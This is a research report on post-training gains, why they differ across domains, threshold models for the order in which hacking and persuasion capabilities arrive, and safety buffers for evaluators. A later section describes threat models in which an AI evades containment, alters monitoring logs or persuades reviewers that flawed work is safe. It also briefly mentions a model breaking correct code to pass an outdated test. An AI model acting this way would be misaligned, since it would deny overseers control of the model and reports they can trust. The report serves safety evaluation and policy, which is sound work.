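Stored facts that a model can't normally recall are an example of a latent ability. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) call post-training elicitation when it makes a model more likely to do something it could already do, and creation when it lets the model do something that was previously out of reach.

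The distinction depends on which behaviours count as accessible to the base model. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, including correct solutions to problems it has no realistic chance of solving. Li and Liu therefore count a behaviour as accessible if the base model can produce it in a limited number of attempts, with limited search and training.

Their argument uses the mathematics of free energy from physics. In many forms of reinforcement learning, a reward pushes the model towards good answers while a penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. The best compromise gives each answer y the probability

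q(y) = p₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p₀(y) is the answer's probability under the base model, R(y) is its reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e⁵, or about 148. If the base model is right 1% of the time, training raises its accuracy to 60%. If the base model is right once in a million attempts, the same training raises its accuracy to only about 0.015%.

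Li and Liu describe four situations:

- The base model already produces the behaviour often. Post-training makes it more consistent, as when a model learns to follow a format.
- The behaviour is rare but appears in a large sample of attempts. Post-training can make it common, which looks like a new ability but is still elicitation.
- Success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Reaching it takes search, tools, feedback on each step or interaction with an environment, and this can create a capability.
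- No attempt comes close. Post-training has nothing to reinforce until the model gets new information or a different kind of training.

The paper contains no experiments, and its formula applies only when training includes the penalty. *Where and What to Reward?* and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) both left the penalty out. Without it, the limit is whether the model ever succeeds during training, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains.

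Whether a task is accessible also depends on the token budget. For example, models could solve some of AISI's hacking tasks with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million.

### Testing for latent skill

Researchers usually test for latent skill by giving the base model many attempts at problems that only the trained model solves on its first attempt. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 29 school mathematics problems. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and a random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. This is strong evidence that training elicited skill the base model already had on these problems, although the test counts a right answer even when the reasoning is wrong.

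Other experiments found signs that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled all the pre-training data for their small models, which is impossible with commercial models. They pre-trained the models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on similar problems made the models more reliable, but didn't increase the number of problems they could solve when given 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations let the models solve problems they couldn't solve before, including some with up to 20 operations.

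The same models could apply their skills to a new type of story problem only if pre-training had included a little of it. Reinforcement learning worked well when simple examples of the new type made up 1% of the pre-training data, but failed when they made up 0.1%. Pre-training therefore limits what later training can add, even when that training creates a real ability.

Cheng and colleagues found that a base model given many attempts can catch up with its trained version on some tasks but not others. On a mathematics contest, a 7-billion-parameter base model caught up when both models had 64 attempts. On logic puzzles that are probably rare in pre-training data, the trained model stayed ahead.

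Gains may also depend on whether a task involves tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) trained a search agent on 200 questions and gave it 64 attempts at each test question. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The agent solved 77 of 100 such questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after.

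Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates ability specifically on sequential tasks, but their data support this only weakly. The agent improved as much on questions with two independent searches, from 82 to 86, as it did on sequential questions. In each group, it got five questions right that it had previously missed and missed one that it had previously got right. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

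The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A model fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same 200 training questions solved only 73 of the sequential questions. The agent with reinforcement learning could solve nine sequential questions that the fine-tuned model could not, and the reverse was true of one.

Elicitation explains how post-training that uses little compute can have a high CEG, since the model already learned the skill in pre-training. But it doesn't explain why the gains differ between mathematics and persuasion, since it applies to both. The most successful enhancements for persuasion were a prompt and a reward model that chose among finished replies. Neither changed the model that wrote the replies, so that model could already produce the more persuasive ones.

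### Equal effort

Developers have concentrated on mathematics and programming. Cheng and colleagues report that the vast majority of published work on reinforcement learning for reasoning trains and tests models only in those two domains. Jin and colleagues suggest that this focus explains why open reasoning models for images often improved only slightly overall. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved across a much wider range of reasoning tasks.

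Effort also depends on how easily programs can check answers. Cheng and colleagues collected training problems in six domains and removed duplicates, noisy examples and problems of unsuitable difficulty. They kept about a third of the 162,000 mathematics problems but less than 2% of the 232,000 science questions, partly because their automatic marking was less reliable in science. A developer who spent the same amount on both domains would get much more usable data in mathematics.

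In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same amount of data for each domain. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems with answers a program could check, from one domain at a time, and tested it in four domains. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
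| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

When each domain had its own training data, mathematics improved no more than science or puzzles, and logic improved about three times as much. This supports the view that the advantage of mathematics comes partly from developers' effort. But the logic result comes from only one type of puzzle, so the model may have learned a method that works only on that type.

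### Spillover between domains

The same table shows that training improves some domains even when the training data contains none of their problems. Mathematics improved by at least 18 points regardless of the training data, while logic and puzzles improved greatly only with their own data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training but little of this kind of logic, which fits the idea of latent skill.

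But part of the spillover is probably the model learning to give its answer in the expected format. The model started at about 40% in mathematics, whereas the same base model scored 71.6% on the same test in *Where and What to Reward?*. In science, it started at about 10% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. After training on mathematics, it still scored below 20%, so that gain is weak evidence of better scientific ability.

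*Where and What to Reward?* gives a better estimate. Training on chat raised the mathematics score by 7.6 points, and an error analysis attributed nearly all of the gain to better reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also kept training their models after they had learned the format, and still found that mathematics, programming and science benefited from training on other domains, while logic, tables and predicting a program's output mostly needed their own data.

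Several other experiments found that skills spread:

- *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved performance in other domains, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics did not.
- Models that practised games in *REASONING GYM* (2025) improved by 21.8% in algebra and 13.1% on tests of cognition, even though they did poorly at the games themselves.
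- Practice in simulated social situations raised scores in mathematics and following instructions by about 2.5 to 3.3 points, according to *MARO* (2026), but added less on tests of knowledge.

Spillover can also be harmful. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on one set of mathematics problems more than doubled a model's score on puzzles but cut its programming score from 67.5% to 29.6%. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics raised the score on one programming test by 24 points. The two experiments used different training data and methods, so the effect of mathematics training on programming depends on more than the two domains.

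The order of training matters too. Yang and colleagues' model scored 38.3% in science after training on science alone, 40.8% after training on mathematics and then science, and 25.4% after training on science and then mathematics.

Agents often get worse at tasks they weren't trained on. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in one simulated environment at a time. Training on household tasks raised success on those tasks by 47 percentage points but lowered success at online shopping from 34.4% to 15.2%. Training on shopping lowered success at household tasks from 25.8% to 10.8%.

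The losses were smaller when the training environment gave the agent more information to process and required longer plans. Training on a box-pushing puzzle preserved other skills better than training on the more realistic household tasks. Adding irrelevant details to what the agent saw, such as the colour of a wall, also reduced the losses in most cases. Liu and colleagues had only four environments, so they treat the link with planning as a correlation, but they tested the added details in a controlled comparison.

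Most of the experiments that found spillover into mathematics used Qwen models. Cheng and colleagues note that Qwen sometimes improves at mathematics even when trained with random or incorrect rewards, and that other model families respond much less. Mathematical ability may therefore be unusually easy to elicit from Qwen, and the spillover may be smaller in other models.

### Office work and software

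Spillover also appears with a larger model and much longer tasks. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 office tasks, none of them software tasks. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic problems in software repositories, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

The office tasks involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and planning. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns with tools and up to 100,000 tokens. Training had two stages:

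1. The model imitated 3,000 successful attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6, at the office tasks. Without this step, it rarely completed enough of a task to learn from a reward.
2. The model attempted each of the 363 tasks eight times per round of reinforcement learning. A program checked the result against several criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria that the attempt met.

On 40 office tasks kept out of training, the model's success rate rose from 10.0% to 27.5%. It also improved by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, an external benchmark of long tasks that involve many tools.

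Ritchie and colleagues propose that the training strengthened four habits that any long task requires: choosing the right next goal, keeping track of relevant information, sticking to the overall requirements, and checking the result. In one software task, the original model wrote a correct parser and then broke it to satisfy an outdated test, while the trained model kept the correct version.

The model's average behaviour across 731 software tasks changed in the same direction. The share of attempts in which it ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. It spent less time rereading the same information, and its solutions added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. These changes are consistent with elicitation, since the office tasks taught the model nothing about the software it had to repair.

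However, Ritchie and colleagues analyzed only successes in detail. The trained model solved 77 software tasks that the original model had failed, but judging from the overall scores, it also failed about 35 that the original had solved. Examining those failures might show whether the new habits sometimes hurt performance.

The experiment also can't show what caused the improvement. Ritchie and colleagues trained one model once, and didn't compare the result with training on shorter office tasks or an equal amount of software training. They also didn't report SWE-Bench Pro scores for the model after the imitation stage alone. The model may have picked up useful habits from Kimi K2.6, in which case reinforcement learning on office work would account for less of the improvement. All four authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so benefits from evidence that such tasks are valuable.

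### Which explanations can the evidence separate?

The table roughly classifies six kinds of task. The last column shows gains from reasoning training or similar reinforcement learning, measured in points.

| Task | Easy to check | Many dependent steps | Common in pre-training | Much developer effort | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Programming | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large |
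| Logic puzzles | Yes | Yes | Rare | Little | Large with their own data |
| Factual recall | Yes | Few | Varies | Some | Small |
| Fiction | No | Few | Yes | Little | Minimal |
| Persuasion | No | Few | Yes | Little | No consistent gain in simulations |

Logic puzzles help separate latent skill from the other explanations. Models get only a little better at them when trained in other domains but a lot better when trained on the puzzles themselves, so a model can improve in a domain that pre-training didn't cover heavily. Coverage seems to matter more for whether training in other domains helps.

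Mathematics and programming have all four advantages, so their results can't show which one matters most. Fiction and persuasion lack three of the four, so it is equally hard to tell which absence limits their gains. The large gain in conversation from a reward model suggests that a suitable reward and some effort could also produce large gains in these domains. That may not hold for persuasion, because conversation tests measure general helpfulness, while a persuasive reply has to change someone's mind.

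Hacking and biology are harder to classify. Like software work, hacking involves many steps and has clear signs of success, while biology combines factual questions with laboratory work that may take days to check. None of these transfer experiments tested hacking or laboratory biology, or whether training on mathematics or office work makes a model more persuasive to people.

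## Do uneven gains widen or close the gaps between capabilities?

Uneven gains from post-training close the gap between two capabilities when the one that needs more training compute gains more, and widen it otherwise. For most pairs of capabilities, including hacking and persuasion, nobody has measured enough to know which is happening. But a simple model shows which numbers matter and how easily post-training could change which capability is ahead.

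### A threshold model

Set a threshold for each capability, such as completing half of a set of day-long programming tasks. Let T be the order of magnitude of training compute at which a plain model reaches the threshold, so T = 26 means 10²⁶ FLOP. Let g be the gain from post-training in the same units. It is the base-10 logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), so a CEG of 10 gives g = 1 and a CEG of 100 gives g = 2. With post-training, a model reaches the threshold at

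10^(T − g) FLOP

The gap between two capabilities is the difference in the training compute they need, in orders of magnitude. Post-training changes the gap from T₁ − T₂ to

(T₁ − g₁) − (T₂ − g₂) = (T₁ − T₂) − (g₁ − g₂)

Equal gains make both capabilities arrive earlier but don't change the gap between them. If capability 1 initially needs more compute than capability 2, a slightly larger gain for capability 1 shrinks the gap. If its gain exceeds capability 2's by more than the original gap, capability 1 ends up needing less compute than capability 2.

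Suppose that coding agency, the ability to carry out programming work independently, has T = 27 and g = 1.5, while persuasion has T = 26 and g = 0.3. These numbers are invented, but the thresholds are close to the size of real training runs. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known run. Plain models reach persuasion first and need ten times as much compute to reach coding agency. Post-training is equivalent to a 32-fold increase in compute for coding agency but only a twofold increase for persuasion, so the thresholds fall to 25.5 for coding agency and 25.7 for persuasion. Post-trained models therefore reach coding agency first, and need only 1.6 times as much compute to reach persuasion.

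If coding agency starts ahead instead, the same gains widen the gap. With T = 26 for coding agency and T = 27 for persuasion, post-training lowers the thresholds to 24.5 and 26.7, and the gap grows from tenfold to about 160-fold.

| Case | Coding agency | Persuasion | First to arrive | Gap in compute | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion starts ahead, plain models | 27 | 26 | Persuasion | 10-fold | 17 |
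| Persuasion starts ahead, with post-training | 25.5 | 25.7 | Coding agency | 1.6-fold | 3 |
| Coding agency starts ahead, plain models | 26 | 27 | Coding agency | 10-fold | 17 |
| Coding agency starts ahead, with post-training | 24.5 | 26.7 | Coding agency | 160-fold | 38 |

The last column assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude), the rate Epoch AI still reported in November 2026. At that rate, a tenfold gap would last 17 months, or between 15 and 20 months across Epoch's 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year. If training compute grew only 2.5 times a year, as fast as the total computing power of newly sold AI chips, the same gap would last 30 months.

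Better training methods would shorten the gaps if they helped both capabilities equally. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap lasts 10 months. But this estimate covers overall AI progress, so it probably includes some of the post-training gains that the model has already subtracted.

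All these conversions assume that the enhancements exist from the start and only compute grows, but developers often discover an enhancement when a large model already exists. Suppose the largest model was trained with 10^25.8 FLOP and persuasion starts ahead, as in the first case. The model is below both thresholds until post-training moves it past both at once, so there is no longer a three-month gap between them.

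### Where the model is too simple

A gap between two capabilities can shrink when measured in compute but grow when measured in performance. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP scores 50 on a software test and 40 on a persuasion test. The thresholds are 60 for software and 44 for persuasion. Ten times as much compute would add 20 points in software and 2 in persuasion, while an enhancement adds 20 points in software and 4 in persuasion.

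| | Software | Persuasion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| T without the enhancement | 26.5 | 28 | 1.5 |
| T − g with the enhancement | 25.5 | 26 | 0.5 |
| Score without the enhancement | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Score with the enhancement | 70 | 44 | 26 |

Persuasion catches up when gains are measured in equivalent training compute, because scale helps it so little that a 4-point gain equals the gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. But whether an existing model crosses a threshold depends only on its score. The persuasion score was 4 points short of the threshold, and the enhancement added 4 points. Returns to scale determine how long developers would have waited for those points without the enhancement.

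The gap in scores is no more reliable a measure, because points on different tests aren't comparable. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale solves this. Ratings based on wins and losses have a real unit, the chance of winning, but it means little outside the contest. The size of each step on a combined index depends on the index's statistical assumptions.

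The choice of threshold matters too, especially where returns to scale are low. In the largest persuasion study, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points. Setting the persuasion threshold one point higher would therefore raise T by 0.63, which is nearly 11 months of growth in training compute. Two researchers could disagree about which capability comes first just because they chose slightly different thresholds.

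Enhancements also combine differently in each domain, so g is not just the sum of the separate gains. The gains from two scaffolds multiplied in full on one search test, but the persuasion reward model added little to models that developers had already post-trained. If two enhancements with a CEG of 5 each combined to 25 in hacking but only 8 in persuasion, that difference alone would change the gap between the two by half an order of magnitude, or eight to nine months.

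The value of g can also change as models grow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) treats progress as the product of two technologies, the base model and reasoning. Under this assumption, a better base model makes each improvement in reasoning worth more, so a domain that benefits from reasoning would pull further ahead of one that doesn't. The paper also suggests that the gains from reasoning may soon level off, which would stop the gap from widening. METR's November 2026 results show no such slowdown in software.

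Finally, some skills serve several capabilities. Planning is one example, since training on office work also improved a model's software engineering. If better planning were equivalent to half an order of magnitude more training compute in both hacking and persuasion, each would arrive about nine months earlier and the gap between them would stay the same. Better planning would probably help more with hacking than with a nine-minute political conversation, but manipulating someone over several weeks also takes planning.

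It is unclear how general such skills are. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), 12 models played 50 strategic games, and a single factor explained only 38% of the variation in their results. Skill in one game therefore only partly predicted skill in another, though some of the remaining variation is probably noise. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (2025) found that how well a model reasoned depended heavily on the topic. For example, DeepSeek-R1 did best in quantitative subjects such as mathematics and physics and was weaker on moral disputes.

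### The case for capabilities rising together

If enhancements are general, the gains are similar in every domain and post-training does not change the gaps between capabilities. A chart in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* shows this view most clearly. A single line rises with compute from GPT-2, labelled as a preschooler, to GPT-4, labelled as a smart high-school student, and then towards an automated AI researcher.

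Redwood Research also puts progress on a single scale, though with more reservations. It guesses that with each tenfold increase in effective compute, a developer could run three times as many copies of a model at 1.25 times the speed, and each copy would rise about 1.2 standard deviations in ability relative to the people in a given profession. One standard deviation is the distance from the median to the 84th percentile.

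The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams are part of the evidence. GPT-4, which had perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, scored 1.4 standard deviations higher on the verbal part of the GRE (for graduate school admissions), 1.2 higher on the LSAT (for law school), 1.0 higher on the quantitative part of the GRE and 0.5 higher on the SAT (for college). The gain on the verbal GRE was nearly three times the gain on the SAT. Redwood Research expects that by the time AI matches top experts in a whole profession, it will be far beyond humans at some subtasks.

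Benchmark scores support the joint view more broadly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank models identically. Benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Much of this agreement comes from comparing models of different ages, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything.

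Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the fewest dimensions that can describe models' benchmark scores. One dimension, to which every benchmark contributes positively, accounts for about half of the variation between models. The second accounts for much less. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and hard mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Claude.

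There are two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, a single ability underlies performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. The scores would look much the same under either explanation.

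If the deep explanation is right, a post-training enhancement developed for mathematics should also help with persuasion. If the contingent explanation is right, each capability's g depends on how much developers have worked on that capability, and capabilities rise together only while developers keep working on all of them.

Claude's profile slightly favours the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the advantage in software persists, but that in mathematics Opus 4.6 and 4.7 score within one point of their overall level. The shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking because Anthropic has worked on mathematics or because its models have improved in general, and the scores can't show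 which.

### The case for capabilities spreading out

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, argues that AI may stay "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and bad at others that seem no harder to people. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, but thinks the order in which it does so and the delays along the way will matter a great deal.

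Her main reason is that reinforcement learning works best where there is a good reward signal, as in mathematics and code. Such a signal is hard to build for business strategy, whose results may take years to appear, or for arranging three children's summer camps. In the threshold model, g is therefore largest where answers are easiest to check, and the gaps widen if those capabilities were already ahead.

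Toner's other reasons have more to do with using AI than with training it. A programmer can paste a codebase into a model, but nobody can paste in a university's finance system, because some of its guidance is outdated and its exceptions depend on knowing whom to call. Some settings also contain adversaries who try to make the AI fail, and some work is physical. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan adds that errors do more damage in some uses than in others. A shopping agent that buys the wrong thing does more damage than a research agent that writes a flawed report. These obstacles can delay an AI system's effects even after the underlying model has passed the threshold.

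In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming for models released between March 2023 and March 2024. That share fell to 80% for models released in the next six months, and to 64% after reasoning models arrived. We'd expect this if reasoning training helped on some tests much more than on others.

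But the last group has only four models, which Krakauer says is too few to confirm a second factor. The share had also started falling before the first reasoning model. Ceiling effects could explain part of the decline, because once most models score above 90% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so they correlate poorly with anything.

More compute doesn't improve all capabilities equally either. *AI Cartography* (2026) separates general capability from abilities specific to each benchmark. At the same level of general capability, larger models did better than smaller ones on a test of broad knowledge, almost no better on two benchmarks of complex reasoning, and slightly worse on another reasoning test. If scale favours knowledge while reasoning training favours mathematics, a new model's relative strengths depend on how its developer divided the budget between the two.

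METR found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were growing at a similar rate to those for mathematics and software, so computer use stays about two years behind for as long as the rates match. But self-driving improved so much more slowly than contest mathematics that the ratio between their time horizons was growing roughly tenfold each year.

METR had almost no other domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether lagging capabilities usually catch up or stagnate. It also warns that benchmarks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on with reinforcement learning, and that people may choose to build benchmarks in domains where they expect progress soon. Both effects would leave the slowest-improving domains underrepresented.

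A large gap can also come from one narrow weakness. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. A better tool for clicking might close much of such a gap without any improvement in planning or knowledge. METR notes that inaccurate clicking may not explain the equally poor results on WebArena, where models could read the text of a web page instead of looking at an image.

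### What the measured gains can settle

The measured gains rule out the strongest version of the joint view, in which an enhancement is worth the same amount of training compute for every capability. Reasoning training was worth far more in mathematics than in fiction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's CEGs in contest mathematics and science differed by a factor of four, and even that difference equals about 10 months of growth in training compute.

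Whether uneven gains widen the gaps between capabilities also depends on where each capability started. Nobody has published T for hacking or for coding agency, and researchers would have to measure it with models in a simple scaffold. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* tracks mathematics, software and hacking separately, but it rescales each index to rise at the same overall pace as general capability. The indices can therefore show a sudden jump in one domain, but not whether one domain has advanced faster than another over several years.

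Even the order in which the capabilities arrive in the worked example depends on which persuasion result we use. The example's gain of 0.3 is close to the g = 0.4 (a CEG of 2.5) from applying the reward model to developers' own models. In the same study, the prompt that asked for facts and evidence had a CEG of 28, or g = 1.4. With that gain, the persuasion threshold falls to 24.6 and persuasion arrives about 15 months before coding agency. A later study found no overall benefit from the prompt in newer models, so the higher figure may already be out of date.

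The persuasion results also weaken the argument that gains will stay concentrated on tasks where programs can check answers, because the reward model learned from conversations with people. A developer with a commercial or political motive could collect far more of these conversations, and developers can redirect this effort faster than training compute grows.

### Which alignment methods come under strain first?

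Alignment methods are the techniques developers use to make AI systems behave as intended. Many rely on people to rate a model's answers during training, check its work and read its explanations. A persuasive model can win their approval for work that doesn't deserve it. Others rely on containment, in which developers run a model on isolated computers, restrict its permissions and use other AI systems to monitor it. A model that is good at hacking can get around those restrictions.

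If a model can hack before it can persuade, containment weakens while people can still judge the model's work. A failed escape attempt may leave records, and reviewers who understand them can repair the software or withdraw the model. If the model can persuade first, the computers stay secure, but the ratings used to train it become less reliable. This is harder to notice because the model has convinced the people who should report the problem. A year between the two thresholds therefore gives more useful warning if hacking comes first.

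The two kinds of method also depend on each other. People decide which permissions a model gets, so a persuasive model may not need to hack anything. Reviewers see a model's behaviour through logs and monitoring software, which a model skilled at hacking could alter. The calculated gap is therefore an upper limit on the warning time.

Whether the earlier or the later threshold matters more depends on what the AI system is trying to do. Automating a whole job requires every skill the job uses, and METR expects the speed of automation to depend on the last skills AI acquires. Evading control may require only one skill. Redwood Research points out that an AI can have many routes to its objective, so a weakness in one domain may not hold it back much. In the example where coding agency starts ahead, post-training makes a plan that needs only coding agency feasible more than two years sooner,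 but a plan that also needs persuasion becomes feasible only five months sooner.

AI models have done very well in recent tests of both skills, such as those on AISI's undefended network and against elite debaters, but those tests don't measure whether models reach the thresholds that matter here. None of the persuasion studies tested whether a model could convince an expert reviewer that flawed code is safe, which is a different task because the reviewer has time, tools and a reason to be suspicious.

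Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* already sets separate critical capability levels for cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. The company has more confidence in the levels for cyber attacks. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses AI companies' documents, Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro reports that both it and Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) still described its threshold for manipulation as "exploratory". Both thresholds mainly concern people who misuse a model, so they don't directly measure whether a model could deceive its overseers or escape from its developer's computers.

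The warning could become much shorter if AI systems take over AI research. Redwood Research's median estimate is that effective compute would then grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year. If the gains were general, a tenfold gap would last two months on average. Redwood thinks containment with fairly ordinary methods would probably fail at the end of that year. Somewhat weaker systems, with strict limits on their speed and number, might just barely be controllable with extensive human auditing. But that auditing relies on human judgement, so a persuasive model would weaken it too.

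AI can also help with alignment research, and that ability has its own threshold. Toner argues that if progress stays jagged, people should develop AI for alignment research and cyberdefence now rather than wait for general progress to deliver it. Gains may be uneven even within alignment research. Post-training could quickly make AI better at finding inputs that make a model misbehave, because success is clearly measurable. Judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound has no clear measure of success, so that ability may improve later than hacking does.

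## What should evaluators and regulators do about uneven gains?

Evaluators should test each dangerous capability with the best enhancements available for it, leave a separate margin in each domain for later improvement, and test again after release. Regulators can keep using training compute to decide which models to examine first, but it can't show what a model will be able to do after others improve it.

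A safety test measures a model on one date, with one set of prompts and tools and one token limit. Over the following months, other people write better scaffolds and fine-tune the model on new data. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the compute for training GPT-4 cost between $30 million and $90 million, while some fine-tuning takes less than 0.01% of a model's training compute, which for GPT-4 would be less than $9,000. Far more people can therefore improve an advanced model than train one, and they may greatly improve its hacking while barely changing its skill in biology.

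### Safety buffers

Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound and adding a safety buffer. Developers would apply protective measures, such as restricting access, before a model reaches the level of capability they consider dangerous, so the measures are already in place if later enhancements improve the model.

Evaluators can add a buffer by lowering the pass mark. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and met a capability threshold if it passed half of the tasks. But a lower pass mark doesn't make up for weak elicitation. In AISI's hacking example, a model that might solve 30% of tasks with a large token budget would miss even a 10% pass mark with a small budget.

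A buffer can also be a multiple of training compute. With a buffer of 6, a developer acts once a sixfold increase in training compute would be enough to bring a model to the dangerous level. This buffer is large enough if the enhancements that appear before the next test have a combined compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of no more than 6.

Suppose those enhancements have a CEG of 30 in hacking, 5 in biology and 2 in persuasion. These numbers are invented, but published estimates vary at least as widely. The table shows how two buffers would perform if training compute grows fivefold a year.

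| Domain | Later gain (CEG) | Buffer of 6 | Buffer of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 30 | Five times too small | Just enough |
| Biology | 5 | Enough, acts 1 month early | Acts 13 months early |
| Persuasion | 2 | Enough, acts 8 months early | Acts 20 months early |

With a buffer of 6, a model that is tenfold short of the dangerous level in hacking gets no extra protection, and the new enhancements then take it past that level. A buffer of 30 prevents this, but if the developer uses it for every capability, it restricts models for more than a year before they could become dangerous in biology or persuasion. Separate buffers of 30 for hacking, 5 for biology and 2 for persuasion would avoid both problems.

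To convert these buffers into test scores, we need to know how much additional compute raises scores in each domain. If tenfold compute adds 20 points on a hacking test, a sixfold buffer is worth about 16 points. In the largest persuasion study, where tenfold compute added 1.59 points, the same buffer is worth 1.2 points. The prompt that asked for facts and evidence added nearly twice that, so anyone who thought of it could have exceeded the buffer without further training.

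Nobody has the data to set these buffers precisely. Davidson and colleagues suggest tracking how much the CEG of the best enhancements rises each year. Evaluators could do this by keeping an old model unchanged and rerunning each domain's tests on it every year with the newest enhancements. The rise in its scores would show how much earlier results had understated what the model could do, although a newer model might gain more or less from the same enhancements.

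### Models that nobody can withdraw

The right buffer also depends on how long it has to last. If the CEG of available enhancements grows by a factor of r each year, a buffer that lasts t years must be

r^t

Lifland and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, very roughly estimated that post-training gains grow tenfold a year, while Anthropic informally put the figure at threefold in an old policy. A company that retests its model every six months would need a buffer of about 3.2 times at the faster rate or 1.7 times at the slower one. A three-year buffer would have to be 1,000 times or 27 times at those same rates.

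A company that runs a model on its own computers can choose the shorter period. It can monitor users' questions and the model's answers, limit how often people use the model, and withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues think such monitoring could reduce the need for a buffer. None of these measures work once someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights (numerical values of its connections). Users can then remove the model's refusals and add any scaffold they like, and the developer has no record of what they do.

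Lifland and colleagues argue that any risk assessment of an open release, theft or leak should account for later enhancements, though they think the existing data is too limited to forecast these enhancements well. A thousandfold buffer would prevent the release of models that may never become dangerous.

Developers can narrow the uncertainty by trying to make their own model dangerous before release, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and hacking. This test measures what a well-funded attacker could achieve now, which developers would otherwise have to guess. It can't account for techniques not yet invented, so developers need to add a buffer to the result.

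A counterargument is that an old open model matters less once better ones are available. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. The argument is reasonable for a model that lags well behind its rivals, but not for the most capable open model in a domain. Because gains are uneven, a model with unremarkable overall scores could be the most capable open model at hacking.

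### What developers' safety frameworks require

Earlier safety frameworks set fixed intervals for testing. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. That October, Anthropic changed its interval to a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements.

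Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Testing every three months had led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. The company also dropped a sixfold buffer and a rule to use 1% of compute for elicitation, because specific methods go out of date and the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. Uneven gains are another reason to avoid a single multiple of effective compute, which assumes that one number can describe progress in every domain.

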